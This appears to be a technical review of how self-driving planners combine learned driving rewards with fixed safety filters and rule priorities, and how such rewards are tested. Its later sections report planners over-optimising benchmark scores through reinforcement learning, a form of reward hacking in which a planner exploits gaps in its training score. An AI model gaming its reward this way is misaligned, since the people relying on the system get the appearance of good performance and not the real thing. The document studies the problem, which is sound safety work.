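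Designers still guess the weights. *Goal-Based Vision-Language Driving* (2025) gives its collision penalty a weight of 0.05 to keep it from overpowering the imitation of correct trajectories. None of these teams derived its weights from an estimate of how bad a crash is compared with a delay or an unusual manoeuvre. Learning from recordings leaves designers fewer weights to set, but the remaining ones determine how much risk the car accepts.

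The reported gains also warrant caution because, as with hand-made rewards, most of these methods train on something close to the score used to evaluate them. DriveDPO, PaIR-Drive, EMPlan and IRL-VLA all train on parts of NAVSIM's score. CRAFT's reward follows Jaeger and colleagues' design, which resembles CARLA's driving score.

In the survey by Yang and colleagues, three policies have results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. EvaDrive's NAVSIM score of 94.9 is level with the human drivers' score, but it completed only 40% of Bench2Drive's routes successfully. DriveDPO scored 90.0 and completed 31%. AutoVLA had the lowest NAVSIM score, 89.1, and completed 58%. The NAVSIM score is therefore a poor guide to how a policy drives once its own actions affect the scene, though the policies differ in too many ways for these results to show that a high score is harmful.

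A collision penalty is most useful for teaching a policy to avoid danger in situations that the recordings barely cover. But the penalty for each crash is finite, so enough progress or similarity to human driving can outweigh it. A designer who does not want this tradeoff can add a fixed filter that removes dangerous trajectories, so that the policy chooses only from the rest.

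## Placing a learned driving style beneath fixed safety rules

In this design, engineers write fixed rules for what the car may do, and the learned reward only ranks the options those rules allow.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described such a division for nuTonomy's cars. They suggested learning details such as how much room to leave beside an obstacle, so that a car could adapt to local driving culture. They argued that even malicious data could not compromise safety if the safety rules ranked above what was learned, but this holds only for dangers that the rules cover.

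### A filter, a priority order and a large penalty

Suppose another car cuts in and the planner can brake hard or gently. Braking hard keeps the required gap but adds 12 points of discomfort. Braking gently adds 1 point but leaves the gap 10 centimetres shorter than required.

| Candidate | Gap shortfall (m) | Discomfort | Total cost at 100 points per metre short | Total cost at 1,000 points per metre short |
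|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Brake gently | 0.1 | 1 | 11 | 101 |

With a penalty of 100 points per metre, the weighted sum ranks gentle braking higher, so the planner gives up 10 centimetres of safety margin for a smoother ride. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points per metre reverses this choice, but the planner would still give up one centimetre for the same comfort. A safety filter would remove the gentle-braking trajectory. A priority order, or rulebook, would also lead to hard braking, because it compares trajectories on the safety rule first and on comfort only if they tie.

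The filter and the priority order give different results when no option is fully safe. If braking hard left the gap 0.4 metres too short and braking gently left it 0.9 metres too short, the filter would reject both and the planner would need another plan. The priority order would still select hard braking. Censi and colleagues deliberately leave out the concept of an infeasible outcome, because a car has to do something even when every option is bad. Their rules therefore measure how badly a trajectory breaks them, for instance by the kinetic energy transferred to people in a collision.

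A learned reward can be ranked below all the safety rules, so that it chooses only among trajectories that tie on every rule. Two trajectories seldom tie exactly on a measured quantity such as distance unless both fully comply with the rule. The learned reward therefore shapes ordinary driving but has almost no influence once the car has to break a rule. A rule that maximized clearance would leave the learned reward nothing to choose between. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) avoids this by giving each rule a threshold and treating every trajectory below it as equally acceptable under that rule.

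A planner choosing among 100 listed candidates can apply a strict priority order by sorting them, but one that computes its trajectory by optimization has to solve a problem for each priority level and another for performance. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that solves a single problem instead, with much larger penalties for safety violations than for shortfalls in traffic law, comfort and efficiency. The researchers, most of them at the self-driving truck company Torc, report a median solve time of 28 milliseconds. They acknowledge that a large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a safety violation.

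They also square each violation, which makes small ones almost free. Suppose that every metre taken off the gap saves 10 points of discomfort. If $s$ is the shortfall in metres and $w$ is the weight, the planner minimises

$$w s^2 - 10 s$$

and always leaves a shortfall of $5/w$ metres, which is 5 centimetres at a weight of 100. With a plain penalty of $ws$, any weight above 10 would remove the shortfall completely. Much the same team proved in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) when a weighted sum matches a strict order, for problems with a convenient mathematical shape (convexity). But the weights that work depend on the scene. In their driving simulations, no single set of weights stayed valid throughout an episode, and the median set had already failed by the next moment they checked.

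### DriveIRL's filter and scorer

Motional's Las Vegas planner, DriveIRL, filters its 50 to 150 candidate trajectories for safety. For each one, the filter simulates the car following the trajectory for one second and then braking at 2.5 m/s², while all other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s². It rejects the trajectory if the distance to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres. The planner replans before the second is up, so the car always has a safe stop available as long as these assumptions hold.

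Suppose both vehicles are travelling at speed $v$ and the candidate holds that speed. If we ignore the time the brakes take to build up, the gap in metres must be at least

$$v \times 1 + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 2.5} - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 3.5} + 1.5$$

At 15 metres per second, this comes to 29 metres, and the filter's limit on jerk adds about five more. A candidate that brakes at 2.5 m/s² from the start needs only about 14 metres. If the car is 20 metres behind the next vehicle, the filter therefore leaves only candidates that slow down.

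The scorer has about 88,700 parameters. A small network processes each feature, an attention mechanism lets the features affect one another, and each feature then receives a score. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, and the weights are also learned by the network. Phan-Minh and colleagues trained it with the maximum-entropy loss on skilled human driving from a set of 182,032 scenes of 11 seconds each, or about 556 hours. They left out scenes with lane changes, so the scorer mainly learned how to follow other traffic.

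They tested variants of the scorer in 1,000 simulated scenes, apparently with the filter off, since they list the filtered version separately. The table gives the main results.

| Version of the scorer | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.840 |
| Without time-to-collision | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.790 |
| Without distance to and speed of the vehicle ahead | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.817 |
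| Without largest jerk | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.825 |
| Without largest sideways acceleration | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.821 |
| Without the car's own recent path | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.697 |
| Without the speed limit | 0.002 | 0.028 | 0.809 |
| Features scored in isolation | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.784 |
| No random shifts to the car's starting position in training | 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.850 |
| Exact human drive as the training target | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.553 |
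| Possibly unsafe trajectories allowed as training targets | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.823 |

Removing time-to-collision reduced safety the most, so without a filter the learned scorer's safety depended heavily on one feature that an engineer had thought to include. For training, the team labeled the candidate closest to the human drive as the human's choice, but that candidate may hit a car that the human narrowly missed. In the last row, the team did not first remove possibly unsafe candidates, so the scorer learned from some of these colliding candidates and the collision rate rose to 0.036.

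The filter itself made a smaller difference. In 3,000 other scenes, it reduced the collision rate from 0.003 to 0.001 and tailgating from 0.017 to 0.006. Comfort fell from 0.830 to 0.815 and progress from 0.986 to 0.971. In all these tests the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so some collisions might not have happened in real traffic.

On the Las Vegas Strip, the car without the filter drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route. The safety driver took over twice because of the car's behaviour and otherwise only where the test rules required it, such as in construction zones. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only where the rules required it. If the filter had made no difference, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance of driving those 6.9 miles without a takeover caused by the car's behaviour.

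### TreeIRL puts the safety work into a search

*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), also from Motional, put a filtered DriveIRL through a much longer test and proposed a successor. It found that most of DriveIRL's candidate trajectories accelerated or braked too much for all but a few scenes, and that filtering sometimes left no suitable candidate.

TreeIRL generates its candidates by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and focuses on those that have scored well. The search picks one of five levels of jerk for each half second of an eight-second plan. This allows about 150 billion sequences, of which it explores 400. It passes 100 promising trajectories to a scorer, trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving, that picks the most human-like one. The search varies only the speed along the centre of the lane, so the planner cannot change lanes.

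The team drove more than 500 miles around Las Vegas, split among four planners.

| Planner | Miles driven | Safety takeovers | Miles per takeover | Miles per report of slow driving | Miles per report of discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 115.8 | 15 | 7.68 | No reports | 1.40 |
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 45 | 1.43 | 5.85 | 1.74 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 87.9 | 13 | 6.76 | 2.84 | 1.05 |
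| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 15 | 17.89 | 134.2 | 2.42 |

The filter cut DriveIRL's takeovers per mile almost fivefold, but reports of slow driving became twice as frequent and discomfort also increased. TreeIRL did better on all three measures. Tomov and colleagues describe its safety as close to 100 times better than DriveIRL's. That figure fits takeovers to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, which DriveIRL needed every 2.57 miles and TreeIRL never needed, but the improvement across all safety takeovers is about 12-fold.

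Takeovers also depend on the safety driver's judgment. When the team simulated what would have happened without the takeovers, a substantial number of cases did not end in a crash. The differences between planners were much smaller in 717 detailed simulations, with front collisions in 3% of runs for TreeIRL and for DriveIRL with the filter, 4% for the search alone and 5% for plain DriveIRL.

TreeIRL has no fixed rule against collisions. Its search maximises a hand-written weighted sum, with weights of 10 each on collisions and clearance, 0.2 on acceleration, 0.1 on keeping to the speed limit and 0.05 on jerk. The formula has an oddity like those Knox and colleagues found in other hand-made rewards. When the car is 10 centimetres behind another, the clearance term subtracts 36 points per step. Once the two overlap, that term disappears, and the collision term subtracts only 10 points if their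 speeds differ by 1 metre per second. Faster crashes are penalised far more heavily, so this may seldom affect the driving. But the learned scorer can choose only from the trajectories the search supplies, and the hand-set weights largely determine those. Motional has since described a planner that learns to generate its trajectories as well as to rank them.

### Correcting a learned plan afterwards

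A team can also let a network plan freely and check only the result. In *SafetyNet* (2021), Vitelli, Chang and colleagues at Toyota's Woven Planet trained a planner to imitate 300 hours of human driving. A fallback layer then checks its trajectory for physical feasibility, likely collisions and four traffic offenses: running a stop sign, running a red light, violating right of way and leaving the road. If the trajectory fails, the layer generates simple alternatives along the lane and picks the acceptable one closest to the original plan.

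| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Learned planner alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving well behind the human's pace | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Here the fixed rules made the ride more comfortable, perhaps because the simple alternatives were smoother than an erratic network's plan. The system still had one collision every 217 miles, although the team counted any approach within 5 centimetres of an obstacle or road edge as a collision. The rules also kept collisions close to zero for planners trained on less than 50 hours of data. A low collision rate for the whole system is therefore weak evidence that the learned part drives well.

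The team then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers, and the fallback layer was in control about 7.9% of the time. *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* (Niendorf and Agon, 2021), a post that the company later updated, reports that the learned planner had become the default on the company's test cars in San Francisco and Palo Alto by the end of 2022.

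Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries, objects to correcting a network piecemeal. In *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, its co-founder Urmson (2024) gives the example of a system that copies the human habit of rolling through stop signs until someone adds code to make it stop. Urmson expects such patches to multiply until nobody can maintain them. Aurora instead encodes the hard rules of the road as invariants, conditions that must hold throughout a drive, and learns the rest from expert drivers.

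According to *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024), Aurora's software proposes many behaviours that a lorry could physically carry out, ranks them and follows the best, many times a second. It learns the ranking with maximum-entropy IRL, which Bagnell helped to introduce in 2008. The invariants are most useful for rare events, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway, where expert recordings may not exist or may show the expert making a mistake. Aurora also has people label simulated situations that drivers rarely meet. This is the company's description of its own design. It includes no test results and does not specify whether every invariant excludes behaviours outright or some only lower their rank.

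### Whether the safety check should be learned

Bagnell points out that a system can only enforce a rule against leaving the roadway if it can locate the roadway. Planners that work directly from camera images often have no map of the roadway, so many teams train a network to predict whether a trajectory is safe. In *DriveReferee*, Yu, Parikh and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes a network learn a rule that is already known. Their system instead learns to predict a map of the drivable area and of the space other vehicles will occupy. It then uses ordinary geometry to check whether the car would leave the road or hit something.

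They compared this check with learned ones on the NAVSIM benchmark, giving each the same two candidate trajectories per scene. The geometric check improved the planner's score by 0.30 points and the best learned check by 0.26. They also trained a network on 66,385 labelled examples to judge trajectories from the same predicted map. Its result was 0.01 points lower than the geometric check's, well within the margin of error.

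This is good evidence that learning the safety checks wasted labels here. However, NAVSIM checks collisions and drivable area geometrically, so a network trained to reproduce the results had little chance of beating the formula. The finding wouldn't apply to questions without a known formula, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road.

A computed safety check can also be wrong. On 5,300 trajectories from difficult scenes, Yu and colleagues' check missed 21% of NAVSIM's collision violations and 37% of its drivable-area violations, even with the true map. It tests only the car's four corners and centre on a grid of 40-centimetre squares. With the predicted map, the estimated distance to the road edge was off by an average of 50 centimetres. The check corrected a serious failure in 53 scenes and introduced a serious failure in 9 scenes. As described, its map of occupied space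 includes only vehicles, so the check would not stop a car from hitting a pedestrian.

Yu and colleagues got more benefit from using the check in training, with the true maps, to build preference pairs. This raised the score by 0.92 points, and running the check in the car afterwards added nothing measurable. The check in the car may still be useful, because a benchmark average barely reflects the rare scenes in which a trained policy fails.

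### What the filter assumes about other drivers

DriveIRL's filter assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes at 3.5 m/s², though a driver in an emergency can brake about twice as hard. It partly compensates by also assuming that the car itself brakes gently. In the earlier example, with a 35-metre gap at 15 metres per second, the car could still stop in time behind a vehicle braking at 7 m/s² if it braked at 5 m/s², the hardest braking among its candidates.

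The filter checks only the vehicle ahead, so it reacts too late to a car that swerves in from the next lane. In 134 simulated scenes with difficult cut-ins, DriveIRL crashed in 34% without the filter and 16% with it, while TreeIRL crashed in 19%. SafetyNet failed in a similar way in one simulated scene, where an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed when SafetyNet's car was already close to the dividing line, and the fallback trajectory could not leave a comfortable distance.

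*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) sets a stricter condition, under which the planner accepts a plan only if the car would still have a safe escape whatever other road users did within certain limits. In practice, those limits assume that they obey traffic rules, so the guarantee does not hold if a driver runs a red light. Without that assumption, the car could hardly enter a junction, because any approaching vehicle might fail to stop.

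### When every candidate fails

If the safety filter rejects every trajectory, the planner needs a fallback, which often has weaker guarantees than an ordinary plan. Mosaic, which chooses between two other planners' trajectories, makes an emergency stop if both fail its checks. Le Large and colleagues raised the braking in that stop from 4.05 m/s², the benchmark's comfort limit, to 8.0 m/s², and the stop doesn't have to pass the checks. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a planner that also brakes when it has no acceptable trajectory, and acknowledges that this lacks the assurance of a verified plan. Braking is usually sensible, but it can leave a car standing on a railway crossing or in front of a lorry that cannot stop.

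*Hope for the Best* has the car keep to the escape it verified one step earlier, which is safer if the earlier assumptions still hold. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out a sequence of fallbacks: stop, reverse to the last position with a safe option, plan again with more candidates, and ask a human operator for help. Reversing suits a slow robot better than a car in traffic. The paper also advises publishing how often the fallbacks are used, alongside the collision rate. This advice applies to both robots and cars, because a machine can avoid collisions by stopping so often that it is useless.

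### Emergencies that justify breaking a rule

A filter that treats every traffic rule as absolute can cause harm. SafetyNet's layer rejects any trajectory that runs a red light, so it would also reject one that edges over the stop line to let an ambulance through. Ranking the rules by priority handles such conflicts better. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car cannot stop before an obstacle but can avoid it by crossing a double line. The car crosses the line because the rule against collisions ranks higher.

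The right order of the rules is not always clear. If crossing the line would cause a collision with an oncoming car, Censi and colleagues suggest giving priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault, which makes it hit the obstacle in its own lane. That seems reasonable if the obstacle is a box, but less so if it is a person. *ScenicRules* (2026) notes that different driving contexts need different orders, and describes an algorithm that swaps priorities to match people's preferences. That would let errors in human judgement affect the safety rules themselves. In the Reasonable Crowd study, the order written by experts matched people's choices about as often as a trained weighted sum did.

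Even when people agree on the order of the rules, they have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Wongpiromsarn gives the example of a car approaching pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead at 15 metres per second. If the car slows down, some of them may think it is letting them cross.

| Manoeuvre | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Impact speed (m/s) | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 15 | None |
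| Slow gently | 1% | 13.2 | Some delay |
| Brake to a stop | 0% | – | Abrupt stop, blocks traffic |
| Move 1 metre sideways | 0% | – | Leaves the lane |

Rules that all put pedestrians first can still make the car drive differently. If the rule allows a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps its speed. If it allows only a smaller chance, the car stops or moves over, depending on how far it may leave its lane. If the rule is based only on the worst possible impact and allows one at 13.2 metres per second, the car slows gently, even though that makes a collision ten times as likely.

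If the rules tolerated no risk, the car would have to stop or leave its lane for every group on the pavement, because someone might always trip. The risk threshold therefore partly replaces the size of the penalty in a weighted sum. A regulator can read the threshold directly and argue about it, whereas the effect of a penalty depends on every other weight.

### A style fitted to choices the filter removes

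People often drive with gaps that DriveIRL's filter would reject. A scorer trained on their driving learns to give those gaps higher rewards, and the filter then removes the candidates that have them. In theory this does no harm, because under the exponential rule the relative probability of two candidates depends only on their own rewards. Removing a third candidate leaves it unchanged, so a correct reward would still rank the remaining ones properly.

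A learned reward is only approximately correct, and training corrects it mostly where it currently assigns high probability. Suppose the human driver followed closely, and the scorer gives close following 98%, gentle braking 1% and hard braking 1%. The scorer already fits this choice well, so training on it will do little to separate the two kinds of braking. If the safety filter then removes close following, the scores provide little basis for choosing between gentle and hard braking.

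The road tests are consistent with this. With the filter, DriveIRL braked too soon and too abruptly, and reports of discomfort became more frequent. Tomov and colleagues instead attribute these problems to the filter leaving too little variety among the candidates, and both explanations may be true. The filter also puts the car in situations that its human demonstrators met less often, because keeping a 35-metre gap at 15 metres per second encourages other drivers to move into it.

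The simplest remedy is to apply the same filter to the candidates in training, so that the scorer is trained on the kind of choices it will make on the road. Removing possibly unsafe training targets partly did this, and TreeIRL goes further by training its scorer on trajectories from its own search. But when the human's drive fails the filter, the target becomes the nearest candidate that passes, which the human did not choose. For those scenes, a team could ask people to compare trajectories that pass the filter, or record drivers told to keep the distances it requires.

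## Testing a learned reward for misdesign and distribution shift

Knox and colleagues suggested checking learned rewards with the tests that most hand-designed driving rewards had failed. The tests need no policy training, so a team can run them before using the reward in a planner.

### Ranking a crash below staying parked

The ordering test takes two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way, such as crashing halfway to the destination and never leaving the parking space, and checks whether the reward ranks them that way too. A single wrong ranking proves that the reward has a flaw, and the flaw is serious if people strongly prefer the drive with the lower reward.

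Testing a reward written as a formula takes a few minutes of arithmetic. A neural reward usually scores only a few seconds of driving, and training on choices within a scene leaves an undetermined constant in each scene's scores, so the total over a whole drive may be meaningless. The tester should therefore compare clips that start from the same moment. DriveReward, which Chen and colleagues trained, takes a camera image and a list of positions as input. A tester could pick a scene with a stationary car ahead, write one trajectory that hits the car and another that stays still, and score both.

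A network can get one scene right and the next one wrong, so the test has to cover many scenes. If the network makes no errors in 300 randomly chosen scenes, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate in similar scenes is below about 1%.

Other pairs test for subtler faults. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a flat collision penalty is the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed, so a tester should check that the reward ranks hitting the pedestrian lower. They also describe a car stuck behind an obstacle, which may get a higher total reward by crashing than by waiting because the penalty for waiting keeps growing. The tester should therefore try long waits as well as short ones.

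Once a policy exists, the same comparison can explain odd behaviour. Knox and colleagues suggest editing the behaviour out of a drive, changing as little else as possible, and scoring both versions. If the edited drive scores lower, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

### Computing the indifference point

A reward can rank a crash last and still accept far too much risk. To measure this, the tester finds the chance of a crash at which the reward is indifferent between making a trip and staying parked:

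$$q = \frac{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{stay}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

Here $G$ is the total reward for each outcome. With 0 for staying parked, +10 for arriving and −100 for crashing, $q$ is 10/110, so driving earns a higher average reward than staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below 9.1%. At that limit, there are ten successful trips for each crash. If a trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, this is one collision every 105 km. A team that wanted at least 500,000 km between collisions would need a crash penalty of about 500,000 points.

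The method works for any choice between a safe option and a gamble. Suppose a neural reward gives 1 point for waiting behind a cyclist, 2 for passing safely and −4 for hitting the cyclist. A planner maximizing this reward would accept up to a one-in-six chance of hitting the cyclist to avoid the wait. The formula uses only ratios of differences, so the constant and scale that demonstrations leave undetermined cancel. Potential-based shaping may not cancel, because the three clips end in different situations.

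NAVSIM's original score, which many recent planners train on, passes the ordering test but does badly on this one. A perfect four-second plan scores 1 and an at-fault crash with another vehicle scores 0. A car that starts at rest and stays there loses all its progress points but keeps those for time-to-collision and comfort, so it scores 7/12, or 0.58, in a scene where it could have moved off. The indifference point is therefore a 42% chance of a crash. If the score were used as a reward, pulling out into traffic with a 40% chance of a crash would have a higher expected reward than waiting. The score was built to compare planners, and it may do that well. But DriveReward learned to predict this score, so it would have the same flaw even if its predictions were perfect.

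### Looking for missing and duplicated features

Driving plans that differ only in an outcome the reward omits get the same score. Knox and colleagues list outcomes that a driving reward might need to cover, including progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. They also warn against counting one outcome twice. A penalty for collisions and another for repair costs both cover damage to the car, so the designer should include repair costs in only one of them. They treat failures of these checks as warnings, because a missing feature may not matter for a particular use.

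A neural reward has no list of features to read, but a tester can change one outcome while holding the others fixed. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) did this to NAVSIM's original score in *When the Score Becomes the Target*. They moved trajectories sideways into oncoming lanes without changing their speeds, and selected 42 pairs that matched on everything else the score measures. The wrong-way versions travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, but the average score changed by 0.00002.

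In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) took recorded human trajectories from 300 scenes and increased the speed at the start of each by 1 metre per second. The score, extended with further traffic rules, changed by less than 0.001 on average. A planner could therefore set off too fast every time it replans with almost no effect on its reward.

To detect duplicated features, the tester can check how the learned reward trades one outcome against another. If the network assigns a higher reward to a ten-minute delay than to a scratched bumper, it may be counting the scratch twice. Someone then has to decide whether the trade-off is reasonable.

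Knox and colleagues demonstrated their checks on hand-written rewards, and the two probes above also tested rule-based scores. The same probes would work on a learned reward because they use only its outputs. However, the trajectories should be physically possible, since a network may give an arbitrary score to a car that jumps sideways.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A team that has a trusted reward can compare the learned one with it directly. Subtracting one reward's values from the other's doesn't work, because doubling a reward changes its values without changing which driving is best. Training a policy on the learned reward and watching it drive can also mislead. Suppose people rank overtaking in a free lane first, waiting second and mounting the pavement last, but the learned reward swaps the last two. The car overtakes correctly in every test with a free lane, but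 mounts the pavement when the lane is blocked.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that avoids both problems. It first removes potential-based shaping. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for moving from situation $x$ to a randomly drawn situation by a randomly drawn action, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over randomly drawn starting situations. EPIC replaces each reward with

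$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\left[m(s') - \bar m\right]$$

Any shaping term appears in $R$ and again, with the opposite sign, in the averages. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Rewards that differ only by shaping and scale have a distance of 0, and exact opposites have a distance of 1.

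A small distance limits how much true reward the car can lose by optimising the learned one. The loss is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2\,D}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\|R\|_2$ is the size of the true reward, and $K$, which is at least 1, grows when the chosen transitions under-represent what the optimised policies do. With a correlation of 0.98, $D$ is 0.1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $K$ is 1, the loss could be as large as $160\|R\|_2$, which is more than the discounted total of $100\|R\|_2$ from earning a reward of size $\|R\|_2$ at every step. The guarantee is very weak unless the rewards are almost identical.

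EPIC also compares rewards on impossible transitions, because it samples the next situation without regard to the first. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward was not trained on such transitions, so its scores for them are likely to be wrong. Their distance, DARD, uses a model of how the world changes to sample transitions that are at least nearly possible. It predicted policy performance better than EPIC did in simulations of multi-agent navigation and a robot arm, but it is less robust than EPIC to differences in how the world changes.

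In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticise DARD for offering no bound on the loss, and EPIC for a bound that covers only optimal policies, which training seldom finds in practice. Their own family of distances removes shaping and other differences that never affect the ranking of policies, rescales the rewards, and then measures the remaining difference. These distances bound the worst-case loss from above and below, so a large distance shows that optimising the wrong reward could do real harm.

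All three distances need a second reward for comparison, and driving has no agreed reference reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with each other and trusting the largest cluster more. This would help with random errors, but rewards trained on the same recordings can share a mistake. The distances also apply to rewards for single steps, whereas many driving networks score a whole trajectory at once.

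### Why accuracy on human driving is not enough

EPIC's bound also shows a weakness in the usual test, which checks a reward on held-out recordings of people driving. If the optimised policy makes a manoeuvre that never appears in those recordings, no finite $K$ exists and the bound gives no guarantee. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), similarly concludes from driving benchmarks that a plan's distance from the recorded path is only limited evidence of safe driving.

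A planner also searches for high scores, so it tends to find the reward's errors. Suppose 1 in 1,000 unsafe trajectories wrongly scores above every safe one, and these errors are independent. A planner with ten unsafe candidates picks an unsafe one about 1% of the time. A planner with 4,096 unsafe candidates, half the total number that DriveDPO considers, does so 98% of the time, even though the reward is equally accurate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise says that a language model's reward has to be reliable wherever optimisation will lead.

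Distribution shift can occur when the car encounters new streets, weather or driving customs, or when the optimiser finds trajectories that no human would drive.

### Moving a reward to a new place

In the roundabout study by Wu and colleagues, moving to a new site more than tripled the sampling method's error for cars driving alone but hardly changed it for merging cars. Perhaps how drivers share a gap varies less between sites than how fast they take a bend. These errors measure distance from human paths, so they don't show whether the reward became less safe.

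DriveReward tested a larger shift, from nuPlan's recordings to the CARLA simulator, and its learned reward kept about three-quarters of the benefit of exact rules. This is encouraging, but most of its labels concern physical events such as collisions, which mean the same thing everywhere. The result is weaker evidence that a learned reward would transfer for customs, such as how firmly a driver may push into a queue.

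Villin and colleagues make the theoretical point that a reward learned in one environment transfers only to environments that depend on the same parts of the reward. This fits the poor results of such a reward in their tests.

A reward network that takes camera images as input also depends on the camera. When *Beyond the Benchmark* moved an object detector to a vehicle with five cameras, the detector scored only 0.041 out of 1 at finding vehicles, even with the correct calibration. Adjusting for the new cameras' position, optics and frame rate raised the score to 0.420 without retraining. A reward network that missed the same vehicles could not penalise hitting them.

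The score used to check a transfer can also change with local driving habits. *CLOVER* (2026) explains that NAVSIM's newer score, EPDMS, cancels a penalty if the recorded human committed the same violation in that scene. This avoids penalizing a planner for crossing a lane line to pass a stopped van, but it also excuses the planner for repeating any of the recorded driver's bad habits.

### Over-optimisation in recent planners

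*When the Score Becomes the Target* compared released planners before and after RL on NAVSIM's score or a close variant. The team first scored single plans, then let the planners drive for four seconds, replanning every half second, in 288 scenes prone to failure. In one version, a simulated controller steered the car along each plan, as in NAVSIM; in the other, the car followed each plan exactly. The table gives NAVSIM's score before and after RL.

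| Planner | Single plans | Repeated planning with a controller | Repeated planning, plans followed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

RL helped three of the four planners when the controller was used, but did serious harm without it, when the car followed its plans exactly. In the test without the controller, Qwen-Drive left the road in 111 scenes after RL, compared with 26 before. In an earlier run of that test, most of its plans had the car slowing down soon, but each new plan raised the speed for the same moment by an average of 2.2 metres per second, so the car never reached the part of the plan where it was supposed to brake.

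These reversals show that the improvement depends on an assumption that the training score doesn't test. They don't show that RL would make the planners worse on a road, because real cars have controllers. Some faults also appeared in the single plans. ReCogDrive-2B's score for driving in the right direction, which carried no weight in its reward, fell from 0.980 to 0.967, and the zigzag in its planned headings more than tripled. NoRD improved on both measures, though it started from a much lower base.

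*Beyond the Benchmark* adapted a planner to a new vehicle and city by training it to imitate local driving, then using RL to raise the score of its plans. The score rose from 0.784 to 0.809, but success in closed-loop simulation fell from 84.4% to 78.1%. The planner had learned from imitation to set off about 0.6 metres per second too fast, and RL did not correct this because it barely affects the score. The test had only 90 four-second events, half of them chosen because the original planner had failed there, so the drop in success amounts to about six events.

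The same experiment on NAVSIM produced no reversal. The training score rose, and closed-loop success rose from 88.3% to 89.6%. *DriveZero* (2026) is another counterexample. Its camera-based planner scored above the human drivers on NAVSIM, and a version trained on more data ranked first among the planners compared on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark, without further training there. Optimising a benchmark score can therefore improve driving, but we can't tell from the score alone whether it has.

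All of these rewards were rule-based. A learned reward misses the same things if it copies such a score, and it adds prediction errors that the policy can exploit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes how researchers measure this exploitation in language models. They score the policy with a second reward model that was not used to train it, and check whether the two scores diverge as the policy moves away from its starting point. A driving team could do the same, preferably with different labels and a different network for the second model.

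### Which remedies have evidence behind them

With an ensemble, designers train several rewards and lower a trajectory's score when the rewards differ on it. Suppose five rewards all give an ordinary trajectory about 2 points but give a strange one 5, 1, 4, 0 and 3. The strange one has the higher average, 2.6, but subtracting one standard deviation reduces it to about 0.75, so the planner chooses the ordinary trajectory. This works only if the rewards differ. Five networks trained on NAVSIM's original score would probably all fail to penalize driving on the wrong side. There is also little evidence that caution helps. In the grid worlds of Bajgar and colleagues, described earlier, planning for the worst plausible rewards barely improved the worst cases and lowered the average.

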